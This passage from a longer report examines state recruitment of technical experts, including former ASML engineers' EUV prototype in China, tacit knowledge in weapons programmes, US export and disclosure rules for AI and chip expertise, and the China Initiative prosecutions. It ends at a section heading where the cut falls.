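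Links through which knowledge could pass to a third state are easier to check. In 2023 researchers at the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia built AceGPT, an Arabic language model, with colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's campus in Shenzhen. The Financial Times reported that some staff worried the Saudi university could lose access to American chips because of such work. G42 said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, and in April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under an agreement with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Such conditions can apply to chips and investment, but not to a graduate who moves to Shenzhen or Paris.

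Some of the worry depends on who is looking, because an approach that nobody reports is not counted. Prokerala, summarising a New York Times investigation, describes a Google AI engineer who met a woman at a New York gym earlier this year. She claimed to come from a town near his childhood home. He reported her and later heard that she was probably a spy. The account does not name a country.

Official counts are also an unreliable measure of foreign interest. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency received about 32,000 reports of suspicious contact in one year and just over 22,000 in a later one, yet the incidents it attributed to foreign entities rose from over 2,700 to roughly 2,900. The figures cover defence contractors and universities. Foreign interest may have grown a little, or analysts may have become better at sorting the reports. A Justice and Commerce Department strike force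 had brought charges in 25 technology cases by the end of 2024, but the Trump administration later disbanded it, so fewer prosecutions after that wouldn't mean that recruiters had lost interest.

One way to separate objectionable conduct from suspicion of a country is to imagine a different country doing the same thing. A contract that claims results another university paid for, and forbids the recruit to mention it, would be objectionable even if a French ministry had written it. So would bugging a conference room for a Canadian company. If a job offer would be acceptable from Paris but alarming from Riyadh, the objection is to what the state might do with the capability. That can be a good objection, but it requires evidence about the state's plans and partners, which the engineer's nationality does not provide.

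The comparison should also include where the expert would otherwise go. In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow with money from the United States, the European Union and Japan. It paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they wouldn't have to sell their skills to countries seeking nuclear or biological weapons. Foreign governments were courting these scientists to slow proliferation, and many of the scientists could take the work without moving.

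## Former ASML engineers in China and the limits of hired expertise

It is hard to know how much the former Soviet weapons scientists could have helped another state, but China's chip industry is a recent test of how far hired experts can make up for missing equipment. American pressure has kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines, and China has hired engineers who used to build them.

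### What an EUV machine does

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The smallest feature they can print is about k × λ ÷ N, where λ is the wavelength, N measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the process and is often about 0.3. The older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light with N = 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. ASML's standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light with N = 0.33, which gives about 12 nanometres.

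Factories can print finer patterns with DUV by exposing a layer several times. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) explain in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that this works down to the 7-nanometre generation of chips, but that China can't effectively go further without EUV. The leading AI chips belong to later generations.

An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors, each of which reflects at most about 70% of it. After ten mirrors, at most about 2.8% of the light is left (0.7¹⁰). If each mirror reflected 65%, only 1.3% would be left, less than half as much. An engineer's experience can't make up for that loss without better mirrors or a much stronger source.

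### The prototype in Shenzhen

A team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The account relies mainly on two unnamed people who knew the project, and the Chinese authorities didn't comment.

The team included recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff, who still had sensitive knowledge but fewer professional constraints. China's chip drive also recruited Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) dates Lin's time at ASML to 2015–2021. Lin's team at a state optics institute in Shanghai has since filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

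The bonuses were the ones Reuters had earlier found in the Qiming programme, 3 to 5 million yuan plus help with buying a home. One veteran engineer also received an identity card in a false name, and in the laboratory he or she recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Some recruits with foreign citizenship reportedly got Chinese passports, although China officially prohibits dual nationality.

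The state courted the former ASML employees in secret, but secrecy alone doesn't make recruitment unlawful. Reuters couldn't determine whether anyone had taken legal action against those in the programme. ASML says it can't restrict where former staff work, though their confidentiality clauses still bind them. Those clauses are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, who then filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support, according to court documents.

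The prototype could generate EUV light but hadn't produced a working chip. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The main weakness was the optics, because the team couldn't get mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. For other parts, the team salvaged old ASML machines and bought second-hand components, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the buyer.

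Reuters' sources thought copying the technology would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. If they are right, the veterans' expertise made salvaged equipment useful but did not replace it. The project is also training about 100 recent graduates who have never worked at ASML. They take apart and reassemble components while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed earn bonuses.

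### What happened in 2026

The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. James reports that by August 2026 the prototype still hadn't printed a pattern on a wafer.

In October Langdao Silex, a start-up from Tsinghua University, showed a separate EUV light source with 90% domestic components. It produced just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company expects to commercialise it in three to five years. Experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade, and suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and weaken support for export controls.

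Progress on the older DUV machines is more tangible. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a state-owned company in Shanghai was leading production. Planned output is about five machines this year and roughly 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). ASML makes about 130 a year. Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the leading Chinese model contains Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

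Analysts at the bank UBS put China's lithography programme roughly where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before ASML began mass-producing EUV machines. At ASML's pace, China would reach mass production in about 2041. Low and colleagues suggest the late 2030s as a starting point for any forecast. The difference between those dates is a very rough measure of what China gains from hired experts, state money and a working example to copy. UBS based its comparison on patents for light sources and lasers, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, so it may not reflect China's progress on mirrors, its weakest area.

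### Bombs, germs and the experts who built them

Researchers who studied weapons programmes had already found that expertise travels with people, but slowly. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a state that wanted nuclear weapons again would partly have to reinvent them.

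Much of their evidence comes from attempts to copy the first American plutonium bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it, but Soviet scientists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Several British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, an advantage the Soviet Union lacked. The two sociologists note in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that the British copy also took longer than the original and had a significantly different design.

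These delays reflect more than tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to produce plutonium, a huge industrial task in the war-damaged Soviet Union. The American laboratory at Livermore is a clearer case, because it opened in 1952 with access to all the written knowledge at Los Alamos and the support of a rich government. Its first two bomb tests failed, and one left the test tower standing. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes the failures partly to inexperience and partly to the designers' choice of novel materials and methods.

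Some evidence points the other way. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a 1960s exercise in which Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but they didn't have to make plutonium or machine the parts, which had occupied thousands of people at Los Alamos and elsewhere.

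Biological weapons programmes show how much the organisation matters. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists, describes a Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that received documents and experienced staff from an older facility. The plant still needed years to adapt the process to its own equipment. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had plenty of money and members with scientific degrees, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody. Its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. Secrecy and a leader whom nobody could contradict made it hard for the cult's scientists to notice and correct such mistakes.

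One expert can be enough when the project is small and the host is competent. In the 1930s, laboratories struggled to build cyclotrons, early particle accelerators, from published papers. The American physicist Merle Tuve solved the problem by hiring one graduate of the Berkeley group that had invented them. An EUV machine, by contrast, has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. A retired light source specialist knows very little about polishing mirrors, so China needs a team covering many specialities and suppliers who can make what it asks for.

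Time also matters because people learn by failing. Dennis estimates that an American weapons laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. A host that punishes failure, or keeps its teams from talking to one another, gets less from the same experts. Huawei, which coordinates much of the Chinese chip effort, isolates its teams to keep the work secret. Aum's example suggests that this isolation limits what Huawei gets from its experts, though Huawei has far more engineers and money than Aum had.

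### Is AI easier to transfer?

AI expertise is in several ways easier to transfer than expertise in lithography. The main software for training neural networks is free, so a researcher who changes employers can use familiar tools on the first day. Small experiments give results in hours or days, while an EUV mirror takes months to make. A training recipe is also closer to a finished model than a bomb design is to a bomb, for anyone who already has the chips, the data and a competent team.

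Tacit knowledge can also turn into a product that anyone can buy. Dennis recalls that PCR, a method of copying DNA, used to need a technician with "golden hands". It now runs on a standard machine. Much of the skill of training a neural network has similarly been captured in shared code and published recipes. A lab would still pay a newcomer for the know-how that hasn't yet been built into tools, but that know-how changes quickly.

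In AI, chips are the equivalent of Zeiss's mirrors, since no AI researcher can make them. But an incomplete EUV machine cannot print anything, while an AI developer can buy, rent or smuggle chips in small numbers, or use worse ones, and still train a useful model.

The conditions that slowed weapons programmes hardly apply to the leading Chinese AI companies, which already have experienced teams and trail the American frontier by months. Those teams can use a new insight immediately, but they may also be close to finding it themselves. A country with good engineers but no experience of large training runs probably gains more from each recruit, while a country with neither may gain almost nothing. If so, a lab that wanted to limit proliferation would also worry about recruiters from countries other than China.

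China's recruitment of chip engineers could matter more for its AI than its recruitment of AI researchers. AI researchers help China make better use of the computing power it has, while lithography engineers might eventually remove the limit on how much computing power it can get.

### When American law restricts the person

Export controls usually apply to goods, but in October 2022 the US Commerce Department also restricted what people could do. Its rule requires US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and anyone in the United States, to get a licence before they ship, transfer or service equipment, software or technology for Chinese plants that make advanced chips. This applies even if none of the items are American. Advanced chips are logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or better and memory chips beyond set limits.

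ASML told its American staff within days to stop serving customers in China. A year later the department exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so the rule now mostly affects Americans working for Chinese firms. Some chose China, including Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese chip equipment maker AMEC, who gave up his American citizenship, according to a 2025 company report.

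The rule can't reach a retired Dutch citizen who moves to Shenzhen. One China watcher called the ASML affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The Dutch government had planned to vet researchers in sensitive fields and expected about 8,000 screenings a year (Government of the Netherlands, 2025). According to Delta's *No knowledge security screening for businesses, cabinet decides*, it has since postponed the university bill and dropped a parallel plan for companies, which it abandoned because it couldn't decide which ones to include. Neither plan would have stopped the Shenzhen recruits, because screening applies to people coming in and the recruits had already left.

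### Conversations as exports

Someone can also break export law without leaving California. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Letting the person inspect a design or describing it aloud is enough. The rule doesn't treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign nationals.

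The deemed export rule applies only if the technology would need a licence to go to the engineer's country. The licence requirements introduced in October 2022 for advanced chip technology did not cover deemed exports, so American chip companies could keep foreign engineers on that work, subject to older controls.

Two exemptions protect open science. The regulations don't cover information that anyone can freely obtain, however useful it is. They also don't cover fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. A professor can discuss such work with a Chinese doctoral student before it is published. The exemption depends on the intention to publish, not on whether the results are harmless. A company's secret training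 method doesn't qualify, even if the same method would have been exempt at a university that planned to publish it.

### Do the rules cover AI expertise?

In January 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover the skill of producing those weights. The department announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, before companies had to comply.

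Some general rules can still apply to AI researchers. Americans need a licence for any work, including ordinary employment, that they know will support Chinese military intelligence. In May 2025 the department warned that training AI models could count as such work. Anyone sending unpublished American technology to companies on the Entity List, a register of restricted foreign organisations, also needs a licence. Zhipu, the developer now known as Z.ai, was added to that list in January 2025. The table shows how these rules seem to apply to different people.

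| Situation | Does US export law require a licence? |
|---|---|
| An American services equipment at an advanced chip plant in China for its Chinese owner | Yes |
| An American joins an unlisted Chinese company to train language models | Generally no |
| An American takes unpublished training methods to a company on the Entity List | Probably, though general skill is harder to classify |
| An American trains a model for a Chinese military intelligence unit | Yes |
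| A researcher in California tells a Chinese colleague about a secret training method | Generally no, though a confidentiality agreement may forbid it |
| A professor discusses work intended for publication with a Chinese student | No |

The military intelligence rule covers the intelligence services of the armed forces, and the MSS is a civilian ministry. In July 2024, the department proposed extending the rule to civilian services. Other laws could apply to an American who knowingly worked for the MSS.

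Congress considered going further in 2024, when a House committee approved the ENFORCE Act. The bill, which didn't become law, would have let the department require licences for Americans' work on certain AI systems abroad. Regulators would have had to decide which knowledge needed a licence, and an AI researcher's knowledge has no measure comparable to a chip plant's feature size. By the time officials had described a valuable training method precisely enough to control it, other labs might well have found it.

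## The China Initiative and American disclosure rules

Export law mostly deals with what researchers hand over, but between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department also prosecuted researchers for omitting information from their forms. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, and the department ended it in February 2022. Prosecutors didn't accuse any of the initiative's three best-known university defendants of passing secrets to China.

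### What the Initiative covered

The Department of Justice (2021) listed ten goals for the China Initiative, covering subjects from trade secret theft to foreign investment and supply chains. One was a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", its term for researchers in laboratories, universities and defence companies whom China was using to obtain technology. The department's case list therefore included professors who hadn't reported Chinese grants alongside military hackers, boat smugglers and the MSS officer Xu Yanjun.

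The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the Initiative. There was no official count of cases, though the department's website listed 71 prosecutions in June 2021, according to *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, a page by APA Justice, an advocacy group for Asian American scientists.

The reporters Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao published the best-known independent count in December 2021. They found 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, and many of the others were abroad or still awaiting trial. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that prosecutors used against Xu and Ding. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which mostly meant undeclared Chinese posts or money. Research integrity cases made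 up more than half of the new cases in 2020. After the reporters asked about the list, the department removed dozens of defendants from its website.

A separate study of all kinds of economic espionage prosecutions, described by MIT Technology Review, found that only 3% involved university workers. It also found that the number of cases fell from 105 under President Obama to 52 between 2016 and 2020, but Obama was in office for eight years. The annual rate was about 13 cases under Obama and 10 to 13 afterwards.

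### Lieber, Chen and Hu

Charles Lieber chaired Harvard's chemistry department, and his research group received more than $15 million from American agencies between 2008 and 2019. In 2012 he signed a three-year Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology without telling Harvard. According to the IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying about his affiliation* (2023), the contract offered him up to $50,000 a month, up to $150,000 in living expenses and about $1.5 million for joint research. In 2018 he told Defense Department investigators that nobody had ever asked him to join Thousand Talents. He later caused Harvard to give a similar false answer to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research.

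A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in December 2021 of making false statements, filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account. Prosecutors asked for 90 days in prison. The judge sentenced him to the two days he had already served, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine.

On 28 April 2025, two years and two days after he was sentenced, Lieber arrived in Shenzhen to work. He now directs i-BRAIN, a state-funded laboratory that develops electronic brain implants, according to a Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2026). The laboratory has its own chipmaking equipment and space in a facility with 2,000 primate cages, and one of his Harvard co-authors has joined him there. In 2024, while he was still under supervision, a court let him visit China at least three times, once for "employment networking".

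Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, called Lieber "Exhibit A" for the inadequacy of American legal tools. But the jury had convicted Lieber of lying and tax offences. Those convictions didn't bar him from working abroad, and they probably made American universities less likely to hire him.

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was charged with wire fraud, filing a false tax return and failing to report a foreign bank account, according to The Tech's *Grant fraud case against mechanical engineering professor Gang Chen dismissed* (2022). The fraud charge concerned Chinese contracts, appointments and awards that he allegedly hid from the Department of Energy. After agents arrested him on 14 January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up.

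A year later prosecutors dropped all the charges. *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2022) cited new information about "materiality", meaning whether an omission could have influenced the agency's decision on the grant. Fraud requires a material falsehood, so if the agency would have funded Chen anyway, even a deliberate omission would not have been a crime.

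Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee, had a part-time contract with Beijing University of Technology that paid about $4,700 a month for at least two months' work a year. He had not listed the contract on the university's disclosure forms. The FBI began investigating him in 2018 on suspicion of economic espionage and secret membership of the Thousand Talents Plan. Thomas (2021), in *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*, reports that both suspicions proved unfounded, but the investigation continued and eventually turned to a rule that stops NASA from paying for collaboration with China.

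The rule was confusing. Some documents suggested that it didn't apply to university staff, and the university's form gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what to declare. Hu had also volunteered information about his Chinese collaborations during one application, but officials at his university and a NASA laboratory deleted the references.

The jury couldn't agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu, writing that "no rational jury could conclude" that he had schemed to defraud NASA (Axios' *Chinese researcher accused of spying under China Initiative acquitted of charges*, 2021). Hu, a Canadian citizen, had already lost his job because he couldn't renew his work permit after his arrest. The university later gave him his job back, with tenure and $300,000 to restart his research (Fox News' *Tennessee university reinstates professor acquitted of ties to China*).

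### Fear and departures

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them, and most of that 45% said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form.

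The survey probably overstates the fear. Scientists chose whether to answer, and the survey was for an advocacy group that formed in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the Initiative's effect. The survey also ran during a wave of hostility towards Asian Americans. Respondents who felt unsafe cited anti-Asian violence (65%) almost as often as government investigations (67%). Still, two other surveys had similar results.

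Far fewer scientists left than considered leaving. The same researchers used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to estimate how many Chinese-origin scientists moved back from the United States each year. The number of junior scientists returning was four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018 and, except in the life sciences, five to six times that level by 2021. The rise sped up after the Initiative began, but most of it came earlier, when Chinese universities were expanding quickly.

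### Money and collaboration

Grants and publications are better evidence than stated intentions. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. It matched them with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The two groups looked alike before 2019, but afterwards the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year.

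By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others, a difference of about 200 people. Some scientists moved to new topics, which on average protected their funding, but it didn't help scientists of Asian descent, those early in their careers or those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology.

The data count grants won, not applications, so they can't show whether agencies rejected these scientists or the scientists stopped applying. Li and colleagues also measured the effect of worsening relations in general. The pandemic made working with China harder in the same years.

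A 2021 survey asked 1,949 researchers at leading American universities about the Initiative. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16% had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration. Of that 16%, 61% wanted to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the Initiative, or about one in ten of all those with recent research involving China.

The Chinese partners were hurt too. *Scientific Isolation?* (2025), by Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, compares Chinese researchers who had often coauthored papers with Americans to those who had often coauthored with Europeans. Relative to the second group, the first group's citations fell by 6% and its papers in top journals by about 9%. China's output kept rising, but a rough extrapolation suggests that losing American partnerships left its top-journal papers about 20% below what they would otherwise have been, and its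 total papers only 4% below.

The lost Chinese work consisted of published papers that Americans could also have read, and Aghion and colleagues cite a study that found losses of a similar size for each affected American life scientist. Someone who wanted to slow Chinese science might still count its losses as a success. Judging whether the Initiative was worth it would require knowing how many thefts or secret contracts it prevented, which nobody seems to have measured.

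### The case for the Initiative

Defenders of the Initiative first cite theft. The Justice Department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60% of its trade secret cases had some link to China. Adam Hickey, a senior official, said that prosecutions since 2015 had involved eight of the ten industries in Made in China 2025, a Chinese industrial plan (The Washington Times (2020)). The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the theft wasn't "a rumor or a baseless accusation", in remarks published by the USC U.S.-China Institute.

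Those percentages partly reflect where investigators chose to look. But courts did convict people of stealing secrets for China in these years, including Xu and the chemist Shannon You. The argument's weakness is that prosecutors could have brought these cases without a special programme, and have kept bringing similar ones since it ended.

The argument for the disclosure cases is that a funder that doesn't know about a second employer can't tell whether it is paying for work that somebody else also owns. When Chen was arrested, Andrew Lelling, then the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, said that working with foreign researchers was legal but that it was "illegal to lie about it", Courthouse News reported. Some scientists had deceived their funders. A rheumatology professor in Ohio received 37 months in prison for false statements and had to pay more than $3.4 million to the NIH.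 James Lewis, a professor at West Virginia University, admitted fraud after signing a Thousand Talents contract.

The government can also respond to nondisclosure with civil settlements, which recover public money without anyone having to prove a crime. In 2019, the Van Andel Research Institute paid $5.5 million to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose Chinese grants to two of its researchers. The Initiative was hardest to defend in cases like Hu's, where prosecutors applied criminal law to rules that the officials running the grant hadn't made clear.

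Matthew Olsen, who headed the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative after a three-month review. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), he said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with Chinese ties. His division would now check grant cases for evidence of intent, materiality and a link to national or economic security, and consider civil or administrative penalties. Scientists who voluntarily corrected an omission would be less likely to face charges.

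### What researchers must now declare

The current disclosure rules come mainly from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which Donald Trump signed in January 2021, in the last week of his first term. President Biden kept it, and the White House published detailed guidance a year later. Senior researchers who apply for federal grants must report:

- every academic or professional post, at home or abroad, whether or not it is paid or full time
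- all support for their research from any source, including help in kind such as laboratory space or staff whom someone else pays
- any part in a foreign government's talent programme, with a copy of the contract if the agency asks for it

Agencies have also moved towards common disclosure forms and must let researchers correct mistakes. They can reject applications, suspend grants or bar people from funding, and they can still refer deliberate concealment to prosecutors.

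These rules would have helped both sides in Hu's case. Hu would have known that he had to disclose a post with a small salary, because even unpaid posts must be disclosed. Prosecutors would have found it easier to prove that an omission was deliberate. But the rules also mean more paperwork for everyone, including the scientists whose main fear was making a mistake on a form.

### When a talent programme is "malign"

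Declaring a post doesn't always make it acceptable. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars anyone who takes part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from working as a senior researcher on a federally funded project. The NSF has required researchers to certify that they aren't in one since May 2024.

To be malign, an arrangement must give the researcher some benefit from a foreign state, or from a body linked to one, in exchange for at least one of nine harmful terms. The benefit can be cash, research money, free travel, career opportunities or an honorary title, so Tsinghua's honorary professorship for Omar Yaghi would have been a benefit, though not a harmful term. The terms can be stated indirectly. The examples in the table are interpretations, and most come from the contracts that the NSF published.

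| Harmful term | Example |
|---|---|
| Transferring an American body's intellectual property or non-public information, or that from a federal grant, without permission | The host claims everything a part-time recruit produces, including work done in the United States |
| Having to recruit trainees or researchers into the programme | A consultant must find members for the host's research centre |
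| Taking a post, or founding a laboratory or company, abroad in breach of the federal grant's terms | A grant holder opens a second laboratory that those terms don't allow |
| Being unable to leave except in extraordinary circumstances | A recruit needs the host's consent and official approval to resign, which might qualify |
| Work that limits the federal project or largely duplicates it | A recruit owes the host nine months a year while running an American grant |
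| Having to win money from the foreign government, with the host as recipient | A consultant must bid for the country's key national projects |
| Having to leave the American employer or funder out of the credits | The host must be the only employer named on papers |
| Having to hide the arrangement from the employer or funder | The contract itself is confidential |
| A conflict of interest or of commitment that breaks the grant's terms | Two employers each expect most of the recruit's working time |

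The other condition is that the sponsor must be a "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or any country the State Department adds), an organisation based in one, or an institution or programme on one of the Pentagon's lists.

Disclosure doesn't cancel any of these terms, which explains why the NSF published the consultant's contract alongside the others.

Suppose Daniel, a professor with an NSF grant for machine learning, accepts a summer post at a university in Shanghai. He declares it, can resign at any time and keeps his American work separate. The post probably isn't malign. It becomes malign if the contract also obliges him to recruit two of his doctoral students, and he then has to give up either the post or the grant. The same contract with a university in Riyadh normally wouldn't be malign, because Saudi Arabia isn't a country of concern, but he would still have to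 declare it.

Congress also exempted talks, papers, open international projects and advice to foreign students, unless an institution or programme on the Pentagon's lists funds or runs them.

All these duties are conditions of federal research funding, which limits their use in AI. An engineer at a frontier lab who works on no federal grant has nothing to declare to the government. Ding's secret job at Rongshu broke his contract with Google but would not have broken any of these rules.

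### Enforcement since 2022

In early 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep advanced technology from hostile states. Unlike the China Initiative, it covered several countries. According to Prokerala, six people told The New York Times that the strike force had been disbanded. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology.

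On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. The name follows an order Trump signed in late September telling agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Xinhua reported in *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Its stated purpose is to make sure AI isn't "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", as quoted by Bonk (2026) in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*.

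The new group is mainly concerned with the misuse of AI, whereas the China Initiative looked for undeclared ties and stolen secrets, and the strike force looked for illegal exports. The new group could take on the theft of a lab's secrets, but little in its announced purpose concerns the recruitment of researchers.

Some members of Congress want the Initiative back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar programme aimed at the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate didn't pass it. Lawyers and activists think the government has revived the approach without the name. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, who was Chen's lawyer (Inside Higher Ed), describing a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Fisher said many of his clients had had their homes searched or been stopped at the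 border.

A defence lawyer naturally meets people under investigation, and there is no public count to check his impression against. He also said most of the investigations hadn't led to charges. This may mean prosecutors have become more careful about what they take to court, as Olsen wanted. But a researcher who is never charged never gets a verdict like the one that allowed Hu to return to his laboratory.

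## Guidance and norms for universities

Prosecutions and grant forms mostly deal with offers that a researcher has already accepted. Before that point, universities depend on advice from counterintelligence agencies. The most detailed recent American example is *Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Resources* list includes an April 2026 bulletin on "non-traditional collectors", the term the China Initiative used for researchers who obtain technology for China.

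Britain's equivalent is called Trusted Research. CPNI's *Trusted Research Guidance for Academics* is an early edition, from before the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) replaced CPNI in 2023. The series has since grown, and the National Cyber Security Centre's *Protecting the UK's thriving Research and Innovation sector* lists separate guides for university leaders, companies and academics who travel to conferences.

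### Partners, contracts, visitors and travel

The American centre warns about approaches that look like ordinary academic requests, such as invitations to review a paper, speak abroad or do consulting work. It suggests watching for a contact who asks for more than the contract covers, wants to stop using official email, or knows a surprising amount about the researcher's work. One South Korean consulting firm that offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to work for unnamed clients turned out to be a front for China's military.

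CPNI tells academics that most research has no sensitive use, and asks them to work out which part of theirs most needs protection. It then advises them to look into the partner, and says an internet search can reveal a lot. In one of its examples, a university checked a foreign partner's finances and export-control compliance in depth before a joint project on facial recognition. A year later, a newspaper exposed the partner's surveillance work for its country's military and police. Details of that work were already well known, but the university's checks had not covered it.

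On contracts, CPNI advises academics to settle who owns the results, to find out which foreign laws bind the partner, and not to assume that the partner will handle compliance. One university discovered that a significant share of its overseas agreements should have gone through export licensing, and had to pause some projects and stop others.

Universities need to keep a central record of visitors, ensure they have the right visa and set clear terms on confidentiality. CPNI describes a university where many people had access to buildings and the network without being in its records. Often an overseas researcher had approached an academic informally and paid for the visit. The American centre describes a Michigan engineering professor who took on a Chinese student. She said she came from a civilian institution but belonged to a college for military officers, and he said she pressed him for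 sensitive information.

For conferences and other travel, the two agencies give similar advice:

- decide beforehand what to discuss and what to leave out
- leave sensitive data at home, and take a clean laptop and phone
- check that any fee is compatible with the employer's rules
- be "polite but firm" when someone presses for more
- notice who wants further contact, and report anything suspicious

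British academics should report suspicious contacts to their manager and university. The American centre suggests reporting them to a campus research security office, the campus police or the FBI. Universities with security clearances have a legal duty to report them.

### Would the advice have helped?

There seem to be no published figures on whether this guidance prevents harmful transfers. Trying it on the earlier cases gives a rough idea.

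The GE engineer whom Xu Yanjun's network invited to Nanjing worked for a company, but the travel advice also fits his trip. He followed the part about refusing to discuss sensitive subjects. If he had followed the rest, the files on his laptop would have stayed in America and GE would have heard about the invitation months before the FBI raised it. But he already knew the rule and expected GE to refuse, so another training course probably wouldn't have changed his mind, though a quicker approval process might have.

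The advice is much weaker against a hidden funder. Helen, an invented professor, had a co-author with money from CGTRI, the institute MI5 linked to Chinese intelligence. She did not sign anything, host anyone or travel. An internet search would have told her that her co-author worked at a real university.

The least useful part of the American bulletin is about "talent poaching". The centre lists the housing and research money that foreign recruiters offer, then asks students and staff to consider the national consequences of where they work. This is an appeal to loyalty and gives universities nothing to act on. As evidence of harm, the centre says China managed to refuel an experimental nuclear reactor while it was running, largely because of publicly available American research. Better screening of partners and visitors would not have prevented access to that research, and the United States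 had abandoned that type of reactor in the 1970s.

### The Turing Institute's study

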